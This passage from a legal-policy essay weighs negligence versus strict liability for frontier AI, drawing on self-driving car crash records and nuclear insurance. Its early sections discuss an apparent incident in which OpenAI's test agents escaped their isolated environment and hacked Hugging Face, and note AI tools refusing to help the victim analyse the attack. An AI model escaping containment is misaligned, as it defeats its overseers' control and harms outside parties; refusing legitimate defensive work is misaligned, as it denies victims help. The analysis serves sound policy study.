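A broader description, such as developing frontier AI, makes the residual risk easier to show because it covers every way a model might do harm. But it also lets the defendant argue that AI is in common usage. A plaintiff could borrow Justice Brachtenbach's argument about elevators and reply that, although a billion people may use chatbots, only a few companies build the models. Ramakrishnan expects this reply to get weaker as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon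 be able to do what its agents did. If both are right, an activity could escape strict liability because it had become common, even though it was no safer.

The rule has also traditionally covered physical harm. Nobody was hurt in *Indiana Harbor* either, but toxic liquid had leaked onto the ground, and the railroad sued for the cost of cleaning it up. Hugging Face could argue that it too had to clean up what someone else let escape. But a court would have to extend the rule considerably to treat compromised computers like contaminated land. The rule would be easier to apply if a break-in stopped a hospital's machines and injured patients.

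OpenAI was running the agents itself, which removes a common obstacle to strict liability for AI. Courts rarely hold a maker or seller strictly liable for what others do with its product, as in *Indiana Harbor*, but OpenAI was in the position of a company that uses dynamite rather than one that sells it.

### The case for strict liability

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published just over a week after OpenAI's admission, argues that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous". Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, starts from developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. If they are right, some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever anyone does, which is what the law means by an ultrahazardous activity. He would make the company hosting a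 model and the person using it jointly liable for the harm. Juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what a careful developer would have done, and large penalties might produce better safeguards.

Porcaro acknowledges the physical-harm problem. He thinks that courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where hacking leads to physical damage, and that state legislatures could adopt the rule themselves.

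His example is weaker than his argument. He calls the OpenAI case "perfect", but he also describes it as a test with few safeguards, and a company that left out precautions it already had can be sued for ordinary negligence.

Henson's 2024 article avoids this difficulty with a narrower claim. Ramakrishnan describes the article as defending strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI models. The intrusion mainly yielded the answers to a test, which is far from a catastrophe, but the same abilities could cause one if used against a power grid.

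The most important argument comes from Gabriel Weil, whose *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Owners of these must pay for the harm they cause even if the owners were careful. Weil thinks negligence law fails for advanced AI because a victim normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer didn't take. For some of the worst failures, nobody may know of a precaution that would have worked. The victims would then get no compensation, because the developer did everything the law requires.

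The liability rule also affects which safeguards developers try to invent. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution, and its agents still do an expected $50 million of harm a year to outsiders. Research costing $10 million a year would lead to a new safeguard that cuts the harm to $20 million. Under negligence, the developer already owes nothing, so the research saves it nothing, and a court may then require it to pay for using the new safeguard. Under strict liability, the research saves the developer $30 million a year in damages.

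Strict liability would also avoid a problem with negligence, which requires jurors to decide what a reasonable developer would do even when a technology is too new to have settled norms. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law and innovation fellow who thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. Unsettled norms matter much less if the only questions are what the AI did and how much harm resulted.

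### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

For harm that no precaution would have prevented, Ramakrishnan relies on the reasoning of *Lance v. Wyeth*, a case in which the careless act was releasing the drug at all. The same reasoning could apply to running a model in a test.

How much this answers Weil depends on the model's benefits. Suppose releasing the model in the example brings the developer $20 million a year in profit and gives everyone else $110 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for. The model does $50 million of harm against $130 million of total benefits, so a court would probably find the release reasonable. Weil is right about this case, because the victims bear the $50 million of losses and the developer has no financial reason to do the research. If the model did $200 million of harm instead, releasing it would be careless and victims could recover.

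With the same figures, strict liability has a different problem, the one that worries Ramakrishnan most. The developer would have to pay $50 million in damages, or $30 million if it did the research and used the new safeguard. Both amounts are more than its $20 million profit, so it would not release the model. The public would lose a model that, with the research, would be worth $100 million a year after subtracting the harm and research costs. Under negligence, the developer releases the model without the research, for a net benefit of $80 million. Strict liability gives the best result only if the developer's profit is more than $30 million, because then it pays for the research and still releases the model.

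The English court in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) took the opposite view, holding that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, the public is better off without it. That makes sense if most of the machine's benefits go to its owner. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose AI is especially likely to benefit other people, and points out that liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market.

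Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit others. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $10 million a year for releasing the model would be enough. Ramakrishnan replies that subsidising the company would not change its decisions about particular answers. However large the subsidy, a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code has a reason to make its model refuse to write that code, even if most people who ask for it are harmless. Only a subsidy for specific capabilities in specific circumstances would help, and he doubts that any government could design one or would enact it soon.

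The aftermath of the break-in illustrates his concern. Commercial AI tools refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, on its own servers to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Strict liability didn't cause those refusals, but it would give developers another reason to build models that refuse.

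Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own would presumably qualify, but he asks whether one that can find flaws in sophisticated code would too, or even one that can find flaws in simple code. He argues that the only sensible way to draw these lines is to compare the risks with the reasons for releasing the model, which negligence already does. This criticism is fair but proves less than he suggests, because courts had to draw lines around blasting too. A legislature could also set a clear threshold in advance, which developers could plan around more easily than a jury's verdict after an accident.

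His argument about benefits to others is strongest for models that a developer releases to the public and weaker for models it keeps for itself. When a company uses agents to speed up its own research, it captures much more of the benefit, while outsiders still bear some of the risk. If strict liability makes the company use its agents more cautiously, no one outside the company loses access to a useful tool. Strict liability therefore looks most defensible for this kind of internal use, which product liability misses.

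Safety tests are an exception. OpenAI runs ExploitGym to learn which safeguards a model needs before release, and other companies benefit from knowing what such models can do. If strict liability made every dangerous test more expensive, developers might run fewer of them. A good rule would have to make developers pay for escapes without discouraging the tests. Developers could respond by monitoring their tests more closely instead of cancelling them, since monitoring does not prevent a test from measuring what a model can do.

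Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would settle such questions case by case, asking what kind of risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue rejects liability without fault for AI financial advice because the remaining risk is market risk, which affects everyone at once and which the adviser can't control. In July, OpenAI was much better able than Hugging Face to reduce the risk of an escape. It is less clear whether anyone could insure that risk, because copies of one model share the same faults and might all escape in the same week.

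### What the label would reward

OpenAI's August account was unusually frank, and a lawyer on either side could use it. The effect of its main statements depends on what a court is deciding.

| OpenAI's statement | If the question is negligence | If the question is abnormal danger |
|---|---|---|
| A team saw unauthorised internet access in late May | Hurts OpenAI by showing that it had a warning | Suggests that the risk was foreseeable |
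| Monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | Hurts OpenAI by identifying a precaution it left out | Helps OpenAI by suggesting that care can control the risk |
| OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents used unknown flaws | Helps OpenAI by showing some care | Hurts OpenAI by suggesting that risk remains despite care |
| Many other models will soon have similar abilities | Makes the next incident easier to foresee | Shows a wider risk, but makes the activity more common |

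The statements about monitoring and isolation reverse their effect between the two columns, as the stove agent developer's plea of unpredictability did.

Delangue calls the break-in the first autonomous agent cyberattack, while some security researchers blame OpenAI for misconfiguring its test environment. According to The Next Web, Delangue's version costs OpenAI more, because a new danger calls for a defence fund, whereas a configuration error calls only for an apology. In court, a configuration error could cost OpenAI more, because it would be strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI would have a defence if nobody could have prevented the escape, unless the court considered the activity abnormally dangerous.

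For now, negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies, so OpenAI's statement about monitoring exposes it to more risk than its statement about unknown flaws. That makes its decision to publish the monitoring statement more impressive, although it was under pressure to explain itself. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and Fortune (2026) describes AI executives demanding more details while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. LASST's complaint then quoted OpenAI's description of the test.

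If courts began to take the abnormal-danger label seriously, developers would have a reason to be less frank about residual risk. Porcaro's argument begins with developers' own accounts of imperfect guardrails. An engineer who writes that no known method can reliably contain the next model provides evidence for a rule that would cost the whole industry money, and her employer's lawyers may prefer that she write something more hopeful. OpenAI's report already uses similar wording when it says that its models can find and exploit security weaknesses "absent sufficient safeguards", which describes a serious danger but also implies that sufficient safeguards exist.

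Proof that AI can be controlled would also become more valuable, because it could keep a court from classifying frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. But a developer can produce reassuring evidence by choosing which tests to run, or by testing its monitors on failures it already understands. Courts should give more weight to evidence from people who have less to gain from the court's decision. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour in this incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

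Once the law labels frontier AI abnormally dangerous, a developer is strictly liable anyway, so it has less to lose by admitting that some risk will remain. Punitive damages could still make a record of ignored warnings expensive. Before the label applies, an admission of remaining risk could help justify it. A legislature could avoid this problem by defining the dangerous activity in statute, for example as running agents with a specified level of hacking ability while their safeguards are off. The label would then depend on what a model can do and how the developer runs it, and applying it would not require an admission from the developer. Developers would still have some reason to underestimate their models' abilities, so outsiders would have to measure them.

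OpenAI has meanwhile faced consequences for its loss of control without any court's involvement. It paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind until it had gathered "more evidence of alignment".

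## Self-driving cars: crash data shown and withheld

Companies that run driverless taxis have far more data than OpenAI, which had only a few incidents from which to judge whether its agents were under control. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo publishes its crash record. Its former rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, withheld the worst part of one crash from regulators. Tesla, whose cars assist a human driver, told the victims of a crash that certain data did not exist, but a researcher later recovered it.

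### Waymo's crash record

Waymo wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles of driving was too little data to support meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

Waymo then studied insurance claims with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. A liability claim is a demand for money from somebody outside the company after a crash, so claims roughly measure the crashes a driver causes. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Property damage claims came to 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 for privately owned cars in the same zip codes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that Swiss Re knew how many claims the human drivers had generated but had to estimate how far they had driven, which weakens the comparison.

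A larger study followed, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo (2024) describes a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than this baseline. Compared only with newer human-driven cars that have driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

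The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. With so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent, even if the human figure is exactly right.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95 percent reduction implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

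The company calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check much of the work. Federal rules require driverless operators to report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used both in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that 78 percent were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

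The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes and for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, used the wider urban area, and got 1.27. Waymo has 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the first measure and about 76 percent fewer on the second. An insurer setting premiums would want to know which baseline is right.

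Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Having no one inside is a benefit if the empty car replaces an occupied one, but less of a benefit if it adds traffic.

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo could beat that average by a wide margin and still lose a negligence case if an attentive person would have braked. In 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The company's fleet-wide record provides little evidence about whether that car should have been going slower.

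### What the record has earned

Waymo doesn't publish its insurance premiums or settlements, so it is hard to tell whether its data has lowered them. California requires driverless operators to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, whether they have an excellent record or are new.

Permits also provide little evidence that a long record helps a company get one. On the same day in August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Neither company then had a record comparable to Waymo's present one. Waymo has since expanded to more cities, and its data probably helped reassure officials, but we cannot know what they would have decided without it.

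In principle, insurers have a standard way to reward such a record. They charge a weighted average of what the company's own claims suggest and what they would charge a typical customer. The weight on the company's own claims, called credibility, rises as the record grows. Suppose an insurer would charge a typical fleet 10 cents a mile, while one company's own claims suggest 1 cent. If the insurer gives the company's record a weight of 80 percent, the price is

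80% × 1¢ + 20% × 10¢ = 2.8¢ per mile.

If the company moves into a snowy city where it has never driven, the insurer might cut the weight to 30 percent, and the price would rise to 7.3 cents. On 100 million miles a year, the difference is $4.5 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* proposes a method for pricing cover when a fleet's operating area changes.

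Waymo benefits from having fewer crashes even if no insurer reads its studies. If an injury claim costs an average of $100,000, the 24 claims that its cars avoided in the larger Swiss Re study were worth $2.4 million, or almost 10 cents a mile. When a crash is someone else's fault, as most are, a company whose cars record their surroundings can often prove it. Teoh and colleagues examined police-reportable crashes across all companies and thought the self-driving car was the likely main contributor in only 14 percent.

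### Cruise and the last twenty feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

The first part of the incident reflects fairly well on Cruise, because a person caused the crash and fled, and the Cruise car did brake. But the dragging showed a failure of control, since a human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car.

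California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video but that internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left it out.

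The consequences had different causes, which makes it possible to separate some of the cost of the crash from the cost of the concealment.

| Consequence for Cruise | Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report to influence an investigation |
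| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 | Withholding information |
| Loss of California driverless permits | All driverless income in the state | Both |

The three penalties for concealment total about $2.1 million, much less than the settlement. If Cruise had faced only those penalties, an unscrupulous executive might have considered leaving out the dragging a reasonable gamble.

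The suspension cost Cruise far more. The Department of Motor Vehicles said on October 24, 2023, that it imposed the suspension because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

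The suspension was probably due in good part to the concealment, but the closure much less so. General Motors blamed the closure on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition, and it had been losing a lot of money on Cruise before the crash. A serious crash can also end a programme without any dispute over a video. Teoh and colleagues say that Uber's 2018 crash, in which a test car killed a pedestrian, and the Cruise crash were each enough to damage public confidence and shut down a programme.

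Even so, the concealment did harm that the crash alone would not have done. A regulator can order a software fix after a car drags someone, and Cruise did recall its fleet to change the software. But once regulators think a company has edited the evidence, they have to doubt everything else it has shown them. Cruise's earlier safety figures could no longer help it much, even if they were accurate.

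The missing mileage also makes it hard to judge Cruise fairly now. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation that might have merited a police report, nearly all of them in 2023. They thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of them, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo. Cruise's share is higher, but the two are hard to compare because most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, while nearly half of Waymo's were in Phoenix. Without comparable mileage figures, the researchers did not calculate Cruise's crash rate, so their study doesn't show whether Cruise was more dangerous than a human driver.

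### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

When a human is still supposed to be driving, a company can argue in its defense that it was not in control. Tesla's Autopilot steers and adjusts speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

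In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that this made Tesla responsible for roughly $43 million of about $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that the driver, McGee, was plainly in control. It stresses that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features: one to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, one to check by camera that the driver was paying attention, and one to brake for obstacles outside the lane.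 The brief replies that these features were not customary in 2019, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that the last could have made cars brake for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

The point about the accelerator is strong, because there are good reasons for a car to obey a driver who is pressing the pedal. The argument from custom is weaker. As in the tugboat radio case, following custom is not a complete defence, and General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's attention. That system was unusual, but it shows that two of the three features were practical. Another problem for Tesla is that McGee may have been inattentive partly because he trusted Autopilot, and the plaintiffs blamed Tesla's marketing for that trust.

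Both sides could use the crash data. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, it showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, so a jury could ask why the system did so little in response. Tesla could answer that the driver had overridden it. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate".

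It is hard to say how much the missing data contributed to the verdict, because the sanction came two months later and the jury also heard about Tesla's design choices and marketing. But a company that wants to blame the driver needs the jury to believe its account of what the car and the driver each did. Tesla was in a poor position to ask the jury to believe its account after denying that it held the best record of those few seconds.

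Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a $200 million punishment makes no sense when the jury put most of the fault on the driver. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court had not ruled by early December 2026.

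### Making one party answer first

The argument that a human was in control can make a safer product more expensive for its maker. Suppose that cars with driver assistance do $100 million of harm a year, and that juries put 80 percent of the fault on drivers. The manufacturer pays $20 million. It could replace the system with one that needs no driver and does only $40 million of harm, but then there would be no driver to blame and it would pay the full $40 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to keep a human nominally in charge, even one who can't realistically pay attention for hours. (Selling rides without paying drivers is a large incentive in the other direction, as Waymo's business shows.)

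Under British law, victims of self-driving car accidents avoid this argument. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 says that if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software was at fault. The insurer and the manufacturer, both large companies with access to experts, can dispute that afterwards. The insurer also has a reason to demand good data before it covers the car.

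The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on this scheme. Before a car counts as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat then cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but can still be responsible for other things, such as insurance or failing to take over when the car issues a proper request to do so. In certain circumstances, the Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a similar rule, Cruise and its managers could have faced far worse consequences than a $1.5 million penalty for not disclosing the dragging.

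The Act's safety standard is also more demanding than the benchmark in Waymo's studies. The Act requires safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a group that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate.

But the rule would not have helped in a case like Benavides, because Autopilot required the driver to keep watching and so would not have qualified as self-driving. A manufacturer can stay outside the scheme by selling driver assistance, and the Act addresses this only indirectly, by restricting marketing that might make drivers think such a car can drive itself. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

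### When accident data can prove control

Car safety is unusually easy to measure. One mile of city driving is much like another, at least after adjusting for the street and the weather. Crashes leave damage, injuries and people with complaints, so a company can't easily hide them all. Human drivers have also covered the same roads for long enough to provide a baseline. Even so, Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, some of them redacted, and could calculate a crash rate only for the company that chose to publish its mileage. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage.

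Rare harms are hard to count even for cars. The human drivers in that study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to cover about 136 million miles without one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo reached that distance only in 2025, five years after it opened its service to the public.

Crash rates are also weak evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled around the city. No one could have predicted from millions of safe miles on ordinary days how the fleet would behave when the traffic lights went out together.

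General-purpose AI has no standard unit of use comparable to the mile driven. One request might ask for a birthday poem, and another might set an agent to work on a company's servers for a day. A developer could report harms per million requests, but that rate would fall if more people asked for poems, even if the agent became no safer. Developers also can't see many of the harms, such as when a user follows bad medical advice without telling anyone. Some uses also have no obvious human baseline. A chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager every night could be compared with a friend, a therapist or nobody at all.

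This method does not work for the worst harms. To show from experience alone that a model would cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years of operation, a regulator would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, by the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes. Developers replace their models within months, and copies running at the same time share the same faults, so running 3,000 copies for a year would not be an adequate substitute. Insurers that cover language models and agents face the same problem.

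Accident data could still provide evidence that a narrow product is safe. For an agent that controls only kitchen appliances, the natural unit of exposure is one home using it for a year. Fires are hard to miss, and similar homes without the agent provide a baseline. If 150,000 homes used the agent for a year without a fire, its developer could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below one fire per 50,000 homes per year, provided that the homes were typical and their risks independent. If the developer then gave the agent access to the residents' email and bank accounts, the fire data would provide almost no evidence about the new risks.

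## Nuclear power: insurance priced by inspection

The companies that insured the first commercial nuclear reactors had no accident record to work from. They expected serious accidents to be very rare but possibly enormous, and there were too few reactors to spread the losses as car insurers do. In 1956 the nuclear insurers formed a pool in which each company would pay a fixed share of any loss, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The pool offered $60 million of liability cover, while no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. But a bad accident could cost far more than $60 million, and the electricity companies were wary of building reactors.

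Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to reassure the nuclear industry. The operator of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms. Except for the federal government, its policy also covers anyone else who helps cause an accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. This directs all claims to the operator's insurance, so victims don't have to work out which company was to blame. Suppliers also don't need separate policies, which would use up the limited nuclear cover that insurers are willing to sell.

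After the most serious accidents, operators and insurers also waive most of their usual defences. As Henson explains, a victim then has to prove only that they suffered damage and that the accident caused it. This amounts to strict liability. Evidence of control therefore cannot serve as a defence, but it can still lower the price of the operator's insurance.

In return, the Act caps what the industry must pay for one accident. The government originally provided part of the money above the private insurance. Congress later replaced this with a second layer, which all the operators pay for after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025:

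| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if the first two layers fall short | The same operators | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |

The cap is therefore a little over $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, and the 95th in the scheme is a closed reactor at San Onofre in California. An operator would owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year towards its share of the second layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide what to do, and the law does not provide a source for the money.

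### What the insurers look at

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which manages the pool, charged an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 to insure a site with one reactor. At that price, and ignoring expenses, the insurers would break even if such a site had a $500 million accident about once every 450 years. They can't check that rate against accident statistics, so they rely mainly on judgement.

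According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most. ANI can learn a lot from these about how much harm an accident could do, but little about how well the operator runs the plant. Evidence of control comes from the reactor's operating history, which includes releases of radioactive material, abnormal events and its record with the regulator. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures and applies a credit or a charge.

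ANI also sends its own engineers to the plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. A newer page, ANI's *Engineering*, adds that they review operating incidents, planned changes to plants and new nuclear technologies. An insurer can therefore learn something about a plant's risk before the plant has an accident, or even before it is built.

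Operators can also get much of their premium back. ANI sets aside about 75 percent of each premium for ten years, then refunds part of it depending on the whole industry's claims. Operators recovered about 70 percent of their 2008 premiums but only 16 percent of their 1989 premiums. A well-run plant can therefore get a smaller refund because of claims against other plants.

Six decades with few large claims made private insurers more comfortable with nuclear risk, but did not persuade them to offer more cover, after inflation, than they had offered with no record at all. In 1998 the pool's members kept 31 percent of the exposure under each policy and passed the rest to other insurers. By 2019 they kept 66 percent. But the most cover an operator could buy that year was $450 million, while the original $60 million was worth more than $500 million in 2019 dollars.

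### Three Mile Island and the peer reviews

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers quickly gave money to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of private insurance then available.

The accident also showed that an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its own plant. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for this purpose, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. AM Best, which rates insurers, notes that NEIL uses nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. After large losses, NEIL can also charge its members up to ten times their annual premium, though it never has.

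The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant about every two years. A notice by Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes a visit to Nine Mile Point in New York, where twenty evaluators spent two weeks following people at work and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO grades plants from 1 (best) to 4, and Nine Mile Point had a 2 at the time.

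According to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), NEIL's members have told INPO to let the insurer read their evaluations at INPO's office. NEIL looks for anything that could affect whether it can insure them. INPO can also suspend a company that refuses to fix serious problems, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance, but as of the report it had never needed to.

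The grade is "a consideration" in what a plant pays the mutual, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reported on testimony by INPO's leaders in 2010. The article doesn't say how much a better grade saves, and Arceneaux and colleagues don't say how large ANI's credits and charges are. The effect of inspections on premiums is well documented, but there is much less evidence that lower premiums make operators more careful.

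Rough arithmetic suggests that the discount on liability insurance matters little. If an excellent record cut a $1.1 million premium by 20 percent, the operator would save $220,000 a year. Reliability is worth far more. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output, and by 2007 the median was above 91 percent. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, that increase adds about $98 million a year in revenue. Some of the work that prevents accidents also prevents shutdowns, so operators have a reason to do it even if no insurer rewards them.

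A discount on liability insurance also could not have repaid the cost of INPO's reviews. INPO's budget for 2007 was $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, while ANI collected about $76 million in premiums that year. NEIL's discounts might be larger, and the threat of losing cover could matter much more than any discount, because an operator can't meet the NRC's requirements without insurance.

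### Why operators watch one another

The second layer gives every operator a financial interest in how the others run their plants. Suppose an accident caused $5 billion in damage. After the first $500 million, the 95 reactors would share the remaining $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million each. A company with 20 reactors would owe almost $950 million for an accident at another company's plant.

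Arceneaux and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of damage to a reactor core somewhere in the United States is about 0.5 percent a year. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every such accident used up the whole second layer. The expected cost would be

0.5% × $158m = $790,000

per reactor per year. But only about one ninety-fifth of this, or $8,300, would come from the risk of an accident at the operator's own reactor. If it halved that risk by itself, it would save about $4,200 a year in expected payments to the second layer. If every operator did the same, each would save $395,000 per reactor. The second layer therefore gives an operator little reason to improve its own plant, but a much better reason to support an organisation that makes everyone improve.

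An operator has other reasons to be careful, since it would also lose its reactor in a meltdown. The second layer can't fully explain why INPO exists. Congress added that layer in 1975, when each reactor's share was much smaller, but the industry set up INPO only after Three Mile Island. INPO gives a broader explanation, which is that the industry recognised that what one company does affects all of them. After a bad accident, the public might turn against every plant, and the regulator might impose expensive new rules on them all.

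### What secrecy buys

INPO and its members keep the evaluations confidential, and members avoid involving INPO documents in litigation. So a shift supervisor can tell visiting colleagues that a safety procedure doesn't work with less fear that a lawyer will read the remark to a jury. The insurer still sees the result. INPO also encourages plants to show their evaluations to the NRC, and makes sure that they report any defect that federal rules require them to.

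Because grades are kept secret, people who live near a plant normally can't see its grade. (Union members learned Nine Mile Point's grade from Bradshaw's notice, but only by chance.) Independent researchers also can't easily check whether plants with poor grades have more accidents or pay higher premiums. Secrecy plausibly makes operators more candid, but it also makes that claim hard to test.

Confidential reviews work only if somebody acts on them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which a company ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though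 companies formally complied with the rules. An industry that reviews itself in private could develop the same habit.

### Is the nuclear record a success?

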